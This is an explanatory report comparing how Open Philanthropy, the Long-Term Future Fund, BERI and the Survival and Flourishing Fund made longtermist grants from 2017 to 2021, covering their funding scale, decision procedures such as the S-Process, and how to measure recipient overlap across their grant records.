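# How smaller longtermist funders' grants differed from Open Philanthropy's before 2022

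## The four funders and what each was for

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who think that most of the people who will ever live are probably still to come, and that the effect of present actions on those people therefore deserves great weight. Longtermist donors pay a good deal of attention to existential risks, which are risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have become. Between 2017 and 2021, they worried most about advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics.

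Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money for longtermist work before 2022. Three smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), gave to many of the same causes. Whether they added anything that Open Philanthropy would not have paid for matters to donors deciding where to give, and to anyone uneasy about a field that relies on one institution's judgement. This is hard to establish because grant records show what a funder paid for, but not what it would have paid for if the others had held back.

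### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy launched in 2014. Its main funder, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this report uses the older name for 2017 to 2021.

Open Philanthropy also funded many causes unrelated to the long-term future. Holden Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it had recommended more than $200 million in grants for 2019. Most of that went to the charities ranked highest by the evaluator GiveWell and to six other areas: AI risk, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, science, farm animal welfare, US criminal justice reform, and the effective altruism movement. Karnofsky again reported more than $200 million for 2020 in *Our Progress in 2020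 and Plans for 2021*, and he and Berger reported more than $400 million for 2021 in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. A fair comparison with the smaller funders includes only what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk, biosecurity and growing the longtermist community, because grants for prison reform or chicken welfare have no bearing on whether a fund for existential risk was doing something new.

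Open Philanthropy's paid staff investigated and recommended its grants. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* records that Daniel Dewey investigated a two-year grant of $705,000 in November 2019. For at least one recipient, a committee set the amount. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which covers the years up to 2024, shows that the grants were large, with a median of about $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million for AI safety. The average is more than six times the median because a few very large grants account for much of the total.

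### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF started in 2017 as one of the EA Funds, a set of pooled funds whose managers decide how to spend donors' money. It made its first grant on March 21, 2017, giving $14,838.02 to BERI, then a brand-new charity. BERI's creator had asked for $50,000, and the manager gave everything the fund had (Long-Term Future Fund, *March 2017*, 2017). A group of other donors and a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) supplied the rest.

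The LTFF's manager expected new ventures to come to the fund before any other. The manager also trusted BERI's other likely supporters to spend their money well elsewhere if the LTFF funded BERI first, and so "did not check much" whether someone else would have funded it. That is sensible for a donor who cares only about the field as a whole, but it doesn't help show that the fund added anything. Four months later, in July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890, about 27 times the LTFF's grant, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The LTFF was earlier, but Open Philanthropy also thought BERI was worth funding.

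By December 2020, five volunteers ran the Long-Term Future Fund: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. In a public question session, they said the fund aimed to improve the long-term course of civilisation by making grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI and pandemics, and by promoting longtermist ideas (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Most of its grants to individuals paid for a career change or a one-off project. Gleave described the approach as "hits-based". The managers were willing to fund projects that would probably fail for the sake of the few that would succeed, and they set a higher bar for renewing a grant than for making it.

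Habryka wanted the fund to specialise in something like venture funding, with other funders taking over once an organisation had established itself. The managers had time to judge small projects, but not to follow an organisation closely enough to justify giving it $500,000 or $1 million every year. The fund also had too little money for grants of that size. Three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used up nearly the whole budget, which implies a budget of a little over $1.5 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the median LTFF grant for AI safety at $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's.

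### From BERI to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, founded BERI in early 2017 to help existential risk researchers. University administration can delay a research group that needs to hire an engineer or pay a contractor quickly. An independent charity can hire or pay them on the group's behalf, and can serve several groups at once.

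BERI also announced a grants programme in September 2017. Its first grants were $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from powerful technologies. In December Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the programme about $5 million. A month later BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, to help it buy a permanent venue. The grants Timelines Wiki lists for 2017 total $470,000, and those for the first three months of 2018 total $905,000, so the CFAR grant exceeded BERI's total for its first year.

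The two roles separated in 2019, when other bodies took over Tallinn's grants to organisations from BERI. Critch oversaw the change, as *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* describes. The main successor was SFF, which started with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme that had come from Tallinn. Impala's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile on a commercial data site, lists BERI's two largest grantees as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that holds SFF's account, with $2.5 million, and CFAR, with $1.7 million. The programme therefore gave more to the next grantmaker than to any other grantee.

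Habryka (2019) wrote in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* that the new fund planned to give $1 million to $2 million in that round, and only to charities, so an individual needed an established charity as sponsor. Habryka also sat on the LTFF, which paid individuals directly. This difference in eligibility will account for some of the difference in who got money.

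The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations, and donors then decide what to pay. It says it is concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which is broad enough to include causes other than AI. The evaluators change from round to round. They state how much each additional dollar to an applicant would be worth, a procedure SFF calls the S-Process. Tallinn's priorities guide them, but they may recommend things outside those priorities. In 2019 the listed grants came from SFF's own account. By 2021 every listed grant came from a named donor, mostly Tallinn, with smaller sums from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and one grant from the Casey and Family Foundation.

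BERI continued as a support charity for university groups, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. Readers of the records need to distinguish this work from BERI's grants programme of 2017 to 2019, which is what "BERI" means in this comparison. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy up to July 2022. The Open Philanthropy grants of 2017 and 2019 went to BERI's staff and to its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy approved of the recipients BERI chose for Tallinn's money.

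### How unequal they were

| Year | Open Philanthropy (AI risk, biosecurity, longtermist community) | LTFF | BERI grants programme | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $25m | $15,000 in March, all it had | $0.5m | – |
| 2018 | about $30m | $1m–$2m | $0.9m by March | – |
| 2019 | about $90m | $1m–$2m | about $2m to SFF, besides other grants | $1.8m |
| 2020 | about $95m | about $1.5m | handed over | $5.4m |
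| 2021 | about $100m | over $2m received from SFF's donors | handed over | $19.4m |

Open Philanthropy spent about $50 on these areas in 2019 for every dollar granted through SFF. Its support for MIRI alone came to about $2.31 million that year (MIRI 2019), more than SFF gave to all its recipients together. By 2021 the ratio was nearer five to one, and SFF had grown almost elevenfold. The median grant on its list rose from $60,000 in 2019 to $221,000 in 2021, counting each donor's contribution separately, so by then it was hardly a small-grants fund. Nearly three quarters of the money SFF recommended from 2019 to 2021 came in 2021, so any comparison that counts dollars mostly describes that year.

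The Open Philanthropy column needs the most caution. Its figures are rough outside estimates, and the two earliest are no more than a fifth of the organisation's estimated giving for the year. For 2019, there is also a breakdown by cause. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose work *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites, estimated that effective altruist spending was about $40 million on AI safety and about the same on biosecurity. The yearly changes are less reliable than the overall scale, because Open Philanthropy often committed several years' money at once. A reader of *Open Philanthropy's allocation by cause area* asked why the AI total kept rising and falling, and was told that the cause was very large grants to new organisations, above all the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute.

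In Open Philanthropy's public database, the category for AI risk sits inside a wider one for longtermism, but the downloadable file keeps only one label per grant. *Historical EA funding data* gives the example of a grant of over $13 million from March 2022 that carried both labels on the website but only "Longtermism" in the file, so anyone filtering the file for AI will miss it. Grants also appeared on the website late, sometimes by months. If a recipient is missing from an old copy of the database, Open Philanthropy may have turned it down, never heard of it, or paid it but not yet published the grant.

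SFF's figures are easier to check because they are sums of listed grants, though the 2019 figure leaves out what Tallinn gave personally alongside that year's last round. Adding the columns together would double-count the roughly $2.1 million that SFF's donors gave to the LTFF in 2021, first as SFF's giving and again when the LTFF spent it.

### Three things the smaller funders might have been doing

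People who want more "funding diversity" may want money to reach different recipients, different people to judge the applications, or the money to come from different sources. One can happen without the others. In April 2019, MIRI announced new grants from BERI and Open Philanthropy together, so two sources were funding the same recipient. Conversely, a fund financed by Open Philanthropy might support people whom Open Philanthropy's own staff would never have considered. Funders with separate names are also not necessarily independent. As late as 2023, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy were still trying to become more independent of each other.

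There are three possible answers to the narrower question of what the money bought. The first is that the smaller funders diverged from Open Philanthropy by backing work it knew about and would not fund. If so, a large share of their money should have gone to recipients that Open Philanthropy never funded, ideally with some evidence that it had the chance. Some of SFF's grants from late 2019 may fit, including $160,000 for the Longevity Research Institute and $100,000 for a meditation project.

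The smaller funders may instead have followed Open Philanthropy. If so, their recipients should overlap heavily with Open Philanthropy's, and Open Philanthropy's grants should usually have come first. This was the order with MIRI, which received a three-year grant of $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, before SFF existed.

The remaining possibility is that the smaller funders did the same work at a smaller scale, which can look exactly like divergence in a list of recipients. Gleave described some LTFF grants as a kind of bridge for people who did not yet meet the hiring bar at AI safety organisations but probably would within a few years. Such people will not appear among the recipients of a funder whose median grant is $257,000. Yet grants to them help the organisations that the larger funder supports, and need not reflect any disagreement about what is worth doing. The share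 of dollars going to "new" recipients is therefore weak evidence of divergence unless one knows what those recipients did and how big they were.

One person can hold all three answers at once. During the Long-Term Future Fund session, someone asked the managers what they would do with $1 billion. One manager guessed that about $100 million over ten years would cover a fair share of the funding for good organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, and that perhaps $40 million would go to more of the fund's usual grants. The same manager also considered buying a large newspaper and giving $10 million to Sci-Hub, the pirate library of scientific papers.

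## How each funder turned evaluators' opinions into grants

Evaluators often disagree about the same application, so a funder needs a way to turn their opinions into a dollar figure. At SFF, one enthusiastic evaluator was more or less enough, and one person's enthusiasm could also direct a lot of money at Open Philanthropy. People commonly explain SFF's stranger grants by saying that projects elsewhere had to win over a group, but that is not very accurate for Open Philanthropy.

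### One officer, then a committee

Open Philanthropy usually relied on the recommendation of a single programme officer, a staff member responsible for one area of giving. The officer could put a recommendation forward without first persuading a group of evaluators.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy tried a different approach with several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, including MIRI. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) gives the reasons. As these organisations grew, the staff found it hard to decide how much to give each one. They also doubted that they understood the organisations well enough to hold them to account, given how much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Other donors sometimes assumed that the staff had investigated these grantees more deeply than they had.

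The committee consisted of staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations. Members read the grantees' submissions and met to discuss each grantee, including how much more money it could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy set each grant at the average of the members' allocations.

Open Philanthropy preferred averaging committee members' allocations to majority or consensus decisions, in order "to preserve scope for individual judgment". If one member of a five-person committee assigns $500,000 to a grantee and the other four assign nothing, the grantee gets $100,000. Under majority vote it would get nothing. Under Open Philanthropy's older procedure, the same member acting as sole programme officer could have recommended the full $500,000. The committee deliberately reduced this individual influence, as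 Open Philanthropy hoped that involving more people would make its judgements less idiosyncratic. Open Philanthropy dissolved the committee in February 2022 and handed the work to two of its teams.

### Votes and discussion at the LTFF

The LTFF's managers voted independently on applications, then discussed them to try to reach consensus. For the first round of 2019, they accepted applications for about a month, and reopened for two more weeks when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. They recommended grants worth $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, had to carry out legal and practical checks before paying anyone.

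The manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation for it. Some of these explanations show how much managers could rely on other people's judgment. One manager recommended funding a doctoral student despite thinking the student's line of research was unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. Researchers the manager trusted were excited about the work, and without their endorsement the manager would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. Another manager backed three independent researchers partly because talking to each of them was so instructive. Several managers could therefore vote on a grant without each having studied the project, and one good conversation could strongly influence a manager's recommendation.

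By July 2021 the fund had switched from application rounds to rolling applications (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). Without a round of applications to compare with one another, managers have to judge each one against a general standard and guess what will come in later.

### How the S-Process works

The "S" in "S-Process" stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), the name refers to a spreadsheet in which donors and recommenders can try out many ways of delegating the money before anyone commits to one.

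Each recommender starts by giving every application a marginal value function. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the organisation has already received in the round. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which a further dollar is worth nothing, and how the curve bends in between. By default it is a straight line:

v(x) = v₀ (1 − x/X)

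Here v₀ is the value of the first dollar, X is the most the organisation could use, and x is what it has received so far. Only the ratios between a recommender's value estimates affect that recommender's choices, so someone who multiplied all their estimates by ten would fund the same things.

Donors then specify value functions "for deferring to each Recommender", much as the recommenders did for the applications (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021). A donor might put a high value on the first $500,000 that one recommender directs and a much lower value on the next $500,000. These functions determine how much of the donor's money each recommender controls.

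The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of six recommenders in the second round of 2021, described the remaining steps in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. The recommenders discussed the applications over several meetings, using software that showed where they disagreed, and revised their curves until a deadline. The program then simulated them taking turns. On each turn, $1,000 of a recommender's budget went to whichever application had the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves. One option was "hold", which meant advising the donors to keep the money for a later round.

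Each simulated turn takes into account all the money allocated in earlier turns. If two recommenders like the same project and one has already given it enough, the other's money goes to something else.

The donors could adjust the results at the end and use what they had learned to make grants that the process had not endorsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists three grants to CFAR from a single round: $212,000 from SFF's own account, $23,000 from McCaleb and $19,000 from Tallinn. An outsider cannot tell from the amounts whether the three donors trusted the recommenders to different degrees or changed the figures afterwards.

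### Grants missing from the list

In the rounds of late 2019, late 2020 and early 2021, each recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. After a veto, a donor could still fund the organisation, but the grant would not appear on the round's list. SFF promised to eventually publish all grants from its own account on its homepage, whether or not a round had endorsed them. The promise did not cover Tallinn's and McCaleb's personal grants, and Tallinn alone gave $2.7 million of the $3.6 million listed for late 2020.

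At least one evaluator disliked each missing grant enough to veto it, so the missing grants are probably odder on average than those on the list. If so, the published record makes SFF look more conventional than it was.

The second round of 2021 gives some idea of how much funding vetoes could block. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) doesn't mention the veto. According to Zvi, the recommenders unanimously agreed to give it up because anyone who held a veto and didn't use it would seem to approve of every grant. Zvi would otherwise have vetoed the AI Objectives Institute, which received $485,000, or 5% of the round's $9.6 million. The total blocked could have been higher, since the other five recommenders might also have used vetoes. Omitting grants worth about that much would matter to anyone counting controversial grants, but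 would barely change a calculation based on total dollars.

### The same opinions under three rules

This invented example shows how the rules differ. Ana, Ben and Carla have $300,000 to give away, and two projects, Steady and Longshot, have applied.

All three evaluators think moderately well of Steady. Each values its first dollar at 6, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. Carla loves Longshot and values its first dollar at 12, with the same straight-line fall to zero at $300,000. Ana and Ben think Longshot is worthless.

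Under majority vote, Steady wins by three to nothing and Longshot loses by two to one. Steady gets everything.

Under averaging, each evaluator divides the whole $300,000. Ana and Ben give it all to Steady. Carla gives $200,000 to Longshot and $100,000 to Steady, because at that split the next dollar is worth 4 to her in either place. Longshot's average is a third of $200,000, or $66,667.

In a simplified S-Process, suppose a single donor trusts Ana, Ben and Carla equally, so each controls $100,000. Ana and Ben give theirs to Steady. Carla always values the next dollar to Longshot at 8 or more and the next dollar to Steady at 6 or less, so she gives all of hers to Longshot.

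| Rule | Steady | Longshot |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $300,000 | $0 |
| Averaging | $233,333 | $66,667 |
| S-Process, equal trust in all three | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| S-Process, twice as much trust in Carla as in each of the others | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| S-Process, half as much trust in Carla as in each of the others | $240,000 | $60,000 |

*Invented figures.*

The biggest difference is between majority vote and averaging. The gap between averaging and the S-Process is smaller, and Carla could close it by assigning the entire $300,000 to Longshot under averaging. Longshot would then get $100,000, the same as in the S-Process with equal trust. Carla controls a third of the money under either method, but under averaging she has to overstate what she wants to use her full third, while in the S-Process she can answer honestly because Ana and Ben have already funded Steady.

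The donor's trust in Carla matters more here than the choice between those two rules. Depending on that trust, Longshot's grant ranges from $60,000 to $150,000. Differences in trust this large are realistic. By Zvi's account, in the second round of 2021 the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money returned to the donors.

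None of these results would change if Ana thought Longshot was harmful instead of merely useless, because she would still vote against it or give it nothing. Zvi considered this a fault of the S-Process, and suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see.

### What happened in practice in 2021

SFF says in its announcements that the S-Process favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In late 2021, a project could get funded with less enthusiasm. Zvi thought that the round had more money than good applications. Any one recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it, and they nearly managed to spend it only by combining everything that any of them considered worthwhile. An applicant mostly had to persuade one recommender that a grant was better than doing nothing. This was due to conditions that year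 as much as to the procedure. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, written after a second turn as a recommender, Zvi again recalled seeing few great opportunities in 2021 but found plenty in 2024.

The straight-line curves also favoured organisations that asked for a lot. Suppose a recommender keeps funding a project until the value of the next dollar falls to some minimum, m. The project then gets X(1 − m/v₀), which is proportional to X, the most it could use. If m is half of v₀, the value of the first dollar, an organisation that can use $1 million gets $500,000, while an equally good one that can use $100,000 gets $50,000. Recommenders could bend the curves to correct for this, but Zvi thought their corrections fell far short. He regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group that received $450,000, and blamed the default curves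 and the group's reasonable request. A small SFF grant may therefore reflect the size of the request more than the recommenders' opinion of the work.

The values recommenders entered were cruder than the formula suggests and worked mostly as rankings. A recommender who seriously estimated the good done per dollar should have found some organisations many times better than others, but nobody entered differences that large.

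The recommenders also had little time to investigate. Several applicants received six- or seven-figure grants on what Zvi considered remarkably little basis, and the recommenders often relied on impressions they already had. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had admitted something similar about its largest effective altruist grantees. A large grant from either funder is therefore weaker evidence of careful study than one might expect.

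Discussion among the recommenders increased some funding and eliminated other funding. A question from Zvi led another recommender to back the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, at a level Zvi thought far too high. It received $699,000. Several organisations that some recommenders had planned to support received nothing after others argued that they were harmful. An organisation needed only one backer under the formula, but that backer had to hear everyone else's objections before the figures were final.

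One of the longest arguments was over the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which plans how to keep people fed after a nuclear war. The recommenders disagreed about how much money it could use, and the highest estimate determined its grant, $979,000. Earlier the same year, a panel with a different membership had recommended $175,000 under the same basic procedure. The change of panel may explain the increase, though ALLFED may also have asked for more the second time.

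Some of the organisations replied. Recommenders had complained that ALLFED overstated the long-run chance of nuclear war by failing to lower its estimate as years passed without one. ALLFED at first denied that this was a mistake, but revised its figures after several hours of discussion with Zvi, who accepted the correction. Zvi's main objection to the AI Objectives Institute was that it had a political agenda. A co-founder denied this and thought the institute had probably explained its work badly. Zvi answered that in that case its public statements were highly misleading, but agreed to talk. A reader with a few years' grantmaking experience called the post one of the most important things for prospective grantmakers in this field to read. This somewhat supports Zvi's account of how such decisions get made, although the reader did not claim to have taken part in this round.

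### Does the rule explain the unusual grants?

The S-Process let through some grants that a majority might have blocked. The AI Objectives Institute is a plausible example, since one recommender strongly opposed the grant and others worried about the institute's political associations. ALLFED would probably have received less if the recommenders had averaged their figures.

But the lack of majority voting can't be what set SFF apart from Open Philanthropy, because Open Philanthropy didn't use it either. A programme officer's recommendation needed only one enthusiast, and the committee's averaging let each member direct a share of the money. If one supporter is enough to produce unusual grants, both procedures should have produced some.

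Both the LTFF's grants and SFF's own complicate the theory that SFF's rule made it adventurous. The LTFF's managers aimed at consensus, yet in the first round of 2019 they recommended giving copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematics olympiad participants. SFF's S-Process, meanwhile, often produced quite conventional results. In the second round of 2021, most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, and 22% went to two grantmakers in that movement, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

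A better explanation may be which projects each funder could consider. The committee divided its budget among large organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, so a new meditation charity could not get a grant from it, however much one member admired the project. SFF, by contrast, issued an open call with an online form for the second round of 2021 and expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021). The recommenders considered and rejected one applicant's proposal to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing.

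They could also seek out applicants. Zvi encouraged Emergent Ventures India, which gives small grants to talented individuals, to apply because he found too little to be excited about in the existing pool. It received $115,000. The LTFF's open applications were open to a wider pool because individuals could apply too.

This explanation fits the committee better than it fits the programme officers, who could recommend organisations that Open Philanthropy had never funded. They were limited instead by which projects they heard about and how large a grant had to be to justify their time.

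The S-Process could be tested more directly with recommenders' own curves, which SFF let them publish if they protected the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. With all six sets from a round, anyone could calculate how each recommender would have divided the whole budget, average the results, and see which grants would have been smaller. If most of the unusual grants remained, the applicant pool would be a more likely explanation for them than the S-Process.

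## Putting the grant records side by side and measuring overlap

Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, BERI and SFF all published their grants, but in different formats and with different gaps. Measuring how far their choices overlapped requires first deciding what counts as one grant and one recipient. The definition of a recipient alone can move SFF's overlap with Open Philanthropy from 30% of SFF's dollars to 67%.

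### What each record leaves out

Open Philanthropy lists its grants in an online database. Staff publish almost all grants, but they withhold some because publicity might endanger a grantee in a hostile country or help political opponents of the grantee's work, or because the grantee asked for privacy (Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*). The database also omits most contracts, and one entry may cover a group of similar grants. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still promises to publish only the "vast majority" of its grants (Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*).

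These gaps probably matter little for well-known organisations but a good deal for individuals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grantees and removed names from some older pages, so if it and the LTFF funded the same student, the match may no longer be visible. Fellowships cause a similar problem because the database entry usually names the programme and not the fellows.

Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of these grants, keeps a second database that is useful for checking the records, though the two don't always agree. For the 2021 class of a doctoral fellowship in AI, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists $1.3 million over five years, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists $1 million.

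The LTFF published payout reports on the EA Funds website. These give each grant's amount and purpose, name the recipient unless they are anonymous, and often explain the decision at length. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, two of them to unnamed people, and mentions two more worth $120,000 that the managers passed to private funders. Private donors didn't have to report anything, so the oddest or most sensitive projects may be missing here too. EA Funds later launched a searchable database, described in *EA Funds has a public grants database*, which also covers only public grants.

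The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the recommendations from all its rounds on one page. This is the most convenient of the four records, but it is incomplete. For the last quarter of 2019, it shows only the grants from SFF's own account, which total $920,000. SFF's announcement at the time also lists 15 grants from Tallinn, worth $1.09 million. The page therefore omits more than half of that round's money and six of its recipients, and it makes the Topos Institute's first SFF money appear to come a year later than it did.

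BERI's record is the hardest to use. BERI publishes information about its activities on a transparency page and files a public annual tax return, Form 990. The return shows which legal entity received money in a tax year, which is often not the project that spent it. Timelines Wiki compiled a list of grants from BERI's regular updates, but it ends in April 2018, well before BERI handed over its grantmaking, so it misses much of BERI's later grantmaking. The list has two grants to MIRI, totaling $200,000, whereas MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits BERI with $1,101,000.

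### Dates, sponsors and grants that never happened

A grant has at least two dates, and in the LTFF's reports the month in a round's name can differ from the month it paid out. The reports list payout dates of 15 August for the July 2018 round, 21 March for the April 2019 round and 2 April for the May 2021 round. This hardly affects checking only whether Open Philanthropy funded a recipient by the end of 2021, but it matters more for deciding who came first, especially as some records give only a month. For example, BERI and Open Philanthropy both awarded CFAR large grants in January 2018, so the month alone doesn't show which came first.

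Multi-year grants can make annual funding look more uneven than it was. For example, Open Philanthropy says its $705,000 grant to BERI paid for one year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Counting the whole sum in 2019 would show a jump that year and nothing from the grant afterward. It makes sense to use the full award when asking whether two funders shared a recipient, but to spread it over its term when asking how much each contributed.

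Fiscal sponsors make a bigger difference. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives money on behalf of a project without charitable status. CFAR did this for LessWrong, the online forum of the rationality community, and MIRI did it for AI Impacts, which researches the likely timing and effects of advanced AI. SFF's list has one column for the organisation and another for the receiving charity, and both are necessary. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, received money through BERI in early 2021 and through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later that year. A computer matching on the receiving charity would treat GovAI as two recipients.

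The LTFF also did not pay every grant its managers recommended. In the first round of 2019, it paid out $48,000 less than the recommended total. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), CEA did not approve a $20,000 grant for work on preventing burnout, and a private donor covered the $28,000 recommended for Harry Potter fan fiction before CEA had decided. A donor later funded the burnout project too.

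A larger case followed that summer. According to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), the fund distributed $415,697, and the managers had also recommended $150,000 for CFAR that the fund did not pay. None of the recipients it paid was a known Open Philanthropy grantee, so the overlap in that round was zero, but including CFAR would have raised it to 27%. The CFAR recommendation belongs in a study of the managers' judgement but not in a study of what the fund's money achieved.

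SFF published recommendations and warned that logistics might prevent some of the grants from being made. Recipients' reports can confirm that a grant was paid, though the amounts don't always match exactly. CHAI (2020) announced $799,000 from SFF, but SFF's list shows $779,000 and names Tallinn personally as the funder. The calculations below use payments for the LTFF and recommendations for SFF.

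### Money that appears in two records

The roughly $2 million that started SFF went from Tallinn to BERI, then to SFF, then to charities. Adding up all three transfers would show about $6 million of giving, although the charities received about $2 million.

Such transfers distort overlap as well as totals. BERI's largest known grants were $2.5 million to the charity that holds SFF's account, $1.7 million to CFAR and $1.1 million to MIRI. Open Philanthropy also funded CFAR and MIRI. The share of this money that went to recipients BERI had in common with Open Philanthropy is 53% if SFF's account counts as a recipient and 100% if it is left out. The lower figure would make BERI's grantmaking look quite independent of Open Philanthropy's, but only because it counts a transfer to another grantmaker.

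The roughly $2.1 million that SFF's donors gave the LTFF in 2021 causes the same problem. One remedy is to count only grants to recipients that are not themselves grantmakers. Removing the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund from SFF's recipients lowers SFF's total from $27.7 million to $24.9 million and raises its overlap with Open Philanthropy from 30% to 34%.

In a less obvious case, the LTFF gave $200,000 in spring 2021 to David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety group at Cambridge. The LTFF's managers expected SFF to want to fund the group too, so they arranged for the first $120,000 of any SFF money to come back to the LTFF. SFF then recommended $1 million. The two listed amounts total $1.2 million, but the group would get $1.08 million under this arrangement. The LTFF expected to get back up to $220,000 of its spending from that round.

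A later version of MIRI's contributor list has separate lines for SFF ($3,372,000) and Tallinn ($1,631,447). Because Tallinn paid for most of the grants SFF recommended, a reader can't tell which line includes a particular gift, and could easily count a gift twice when combining MIRI's Tallinn line with SFF's own list.

### SFF's totals by round

With Tallinn's missing grants restored, SFF's six rounds come to $27.68 million.

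| Round | SFF's account | Tallinn | Other donors | Total | Known overlap with Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $0.88m | – | – | $0.88m | 59% |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $0.92m | $1.09m | – | $2.01m | 28% |
| 2020, first half | $0.65m | $0.92m | $0.25m | $1.82m | 37% |
| 2020, second half | $0.65m | $2.71m | $0.25m | $3.61m | 73% |
| 2021, first half | – | $9.51m | $0.24m | $9.76m | 24% |
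| 2021, second half | – | $8.86m | $0.75m | $9.61m | 17% |
| All rounds | $3.10m | $23.09m | $1.49m | $27.68m | 30% |

*Sums of listed recommendations, rounded separately. SFF's account in late 2020 includes one grant of $218,000 whose source the list gives as "SAF".*

The combined list alone totals $26.59 million, so leaving out Tallinn's grants would lower the total by only 4%. The omission matters more for the early years, as it would lower the 2019 total from $2.89 million to $1.80 million and raise the overlap for that last quarter from 28% to 32%.

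The overlap column uses the strictest reasonable matching rule, explained below, and its figures vary widely between rounds. The 73% for late 2020 is due in large part to CHAI and MIRI, which together received $1.32 million, over a third of the round. In late 2021 the largest recipients were the LTFF, the Center on Long-Term Risk, ALLFED and Alpenglow, a British policy organisation, and none of them counts as a match under that rule. A few large grants can therefore change a round's figure by tens of percentage points.

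### Measuring overlap by dollars and by count

Recipient overlap can mean a share of the dollars or a share of the recipients:

overlap by dollars = dollars to recipients that Open Philanthropy also funded before the end of 2021 ÷ all dollars granted

overlap by count = number of those shared recipients ÷ number of all recipients

A fund that gave MIRI $900,000 and ten students $10,000 each would have a 90% overlap with Open Philanthropy by dollars and a 9% overlap by number of grants. Both figures would be right, but the dollar figure shows where the money went, while the grant figure is closer to measuring how often the managers picked someone Open Philanthropy hadn't.

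A recipient counts as shared here only when there is good evidence of a particular Open Philanthropy grant or funding relationship. The LTFF's July 2018 report refers readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for MIRI, CFAR, 80,000 Hours and CEA. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 in August 2015. Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications* records a May 2018 grant to Ought, a non-profit testing ways to make AI reasoning easier to check. Open Philanthropy says it helped launch CHAI, and it funded BERI from 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* names GovAI as a grantee. GovAI was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also counts as shared. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) received support in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk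 Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship*.

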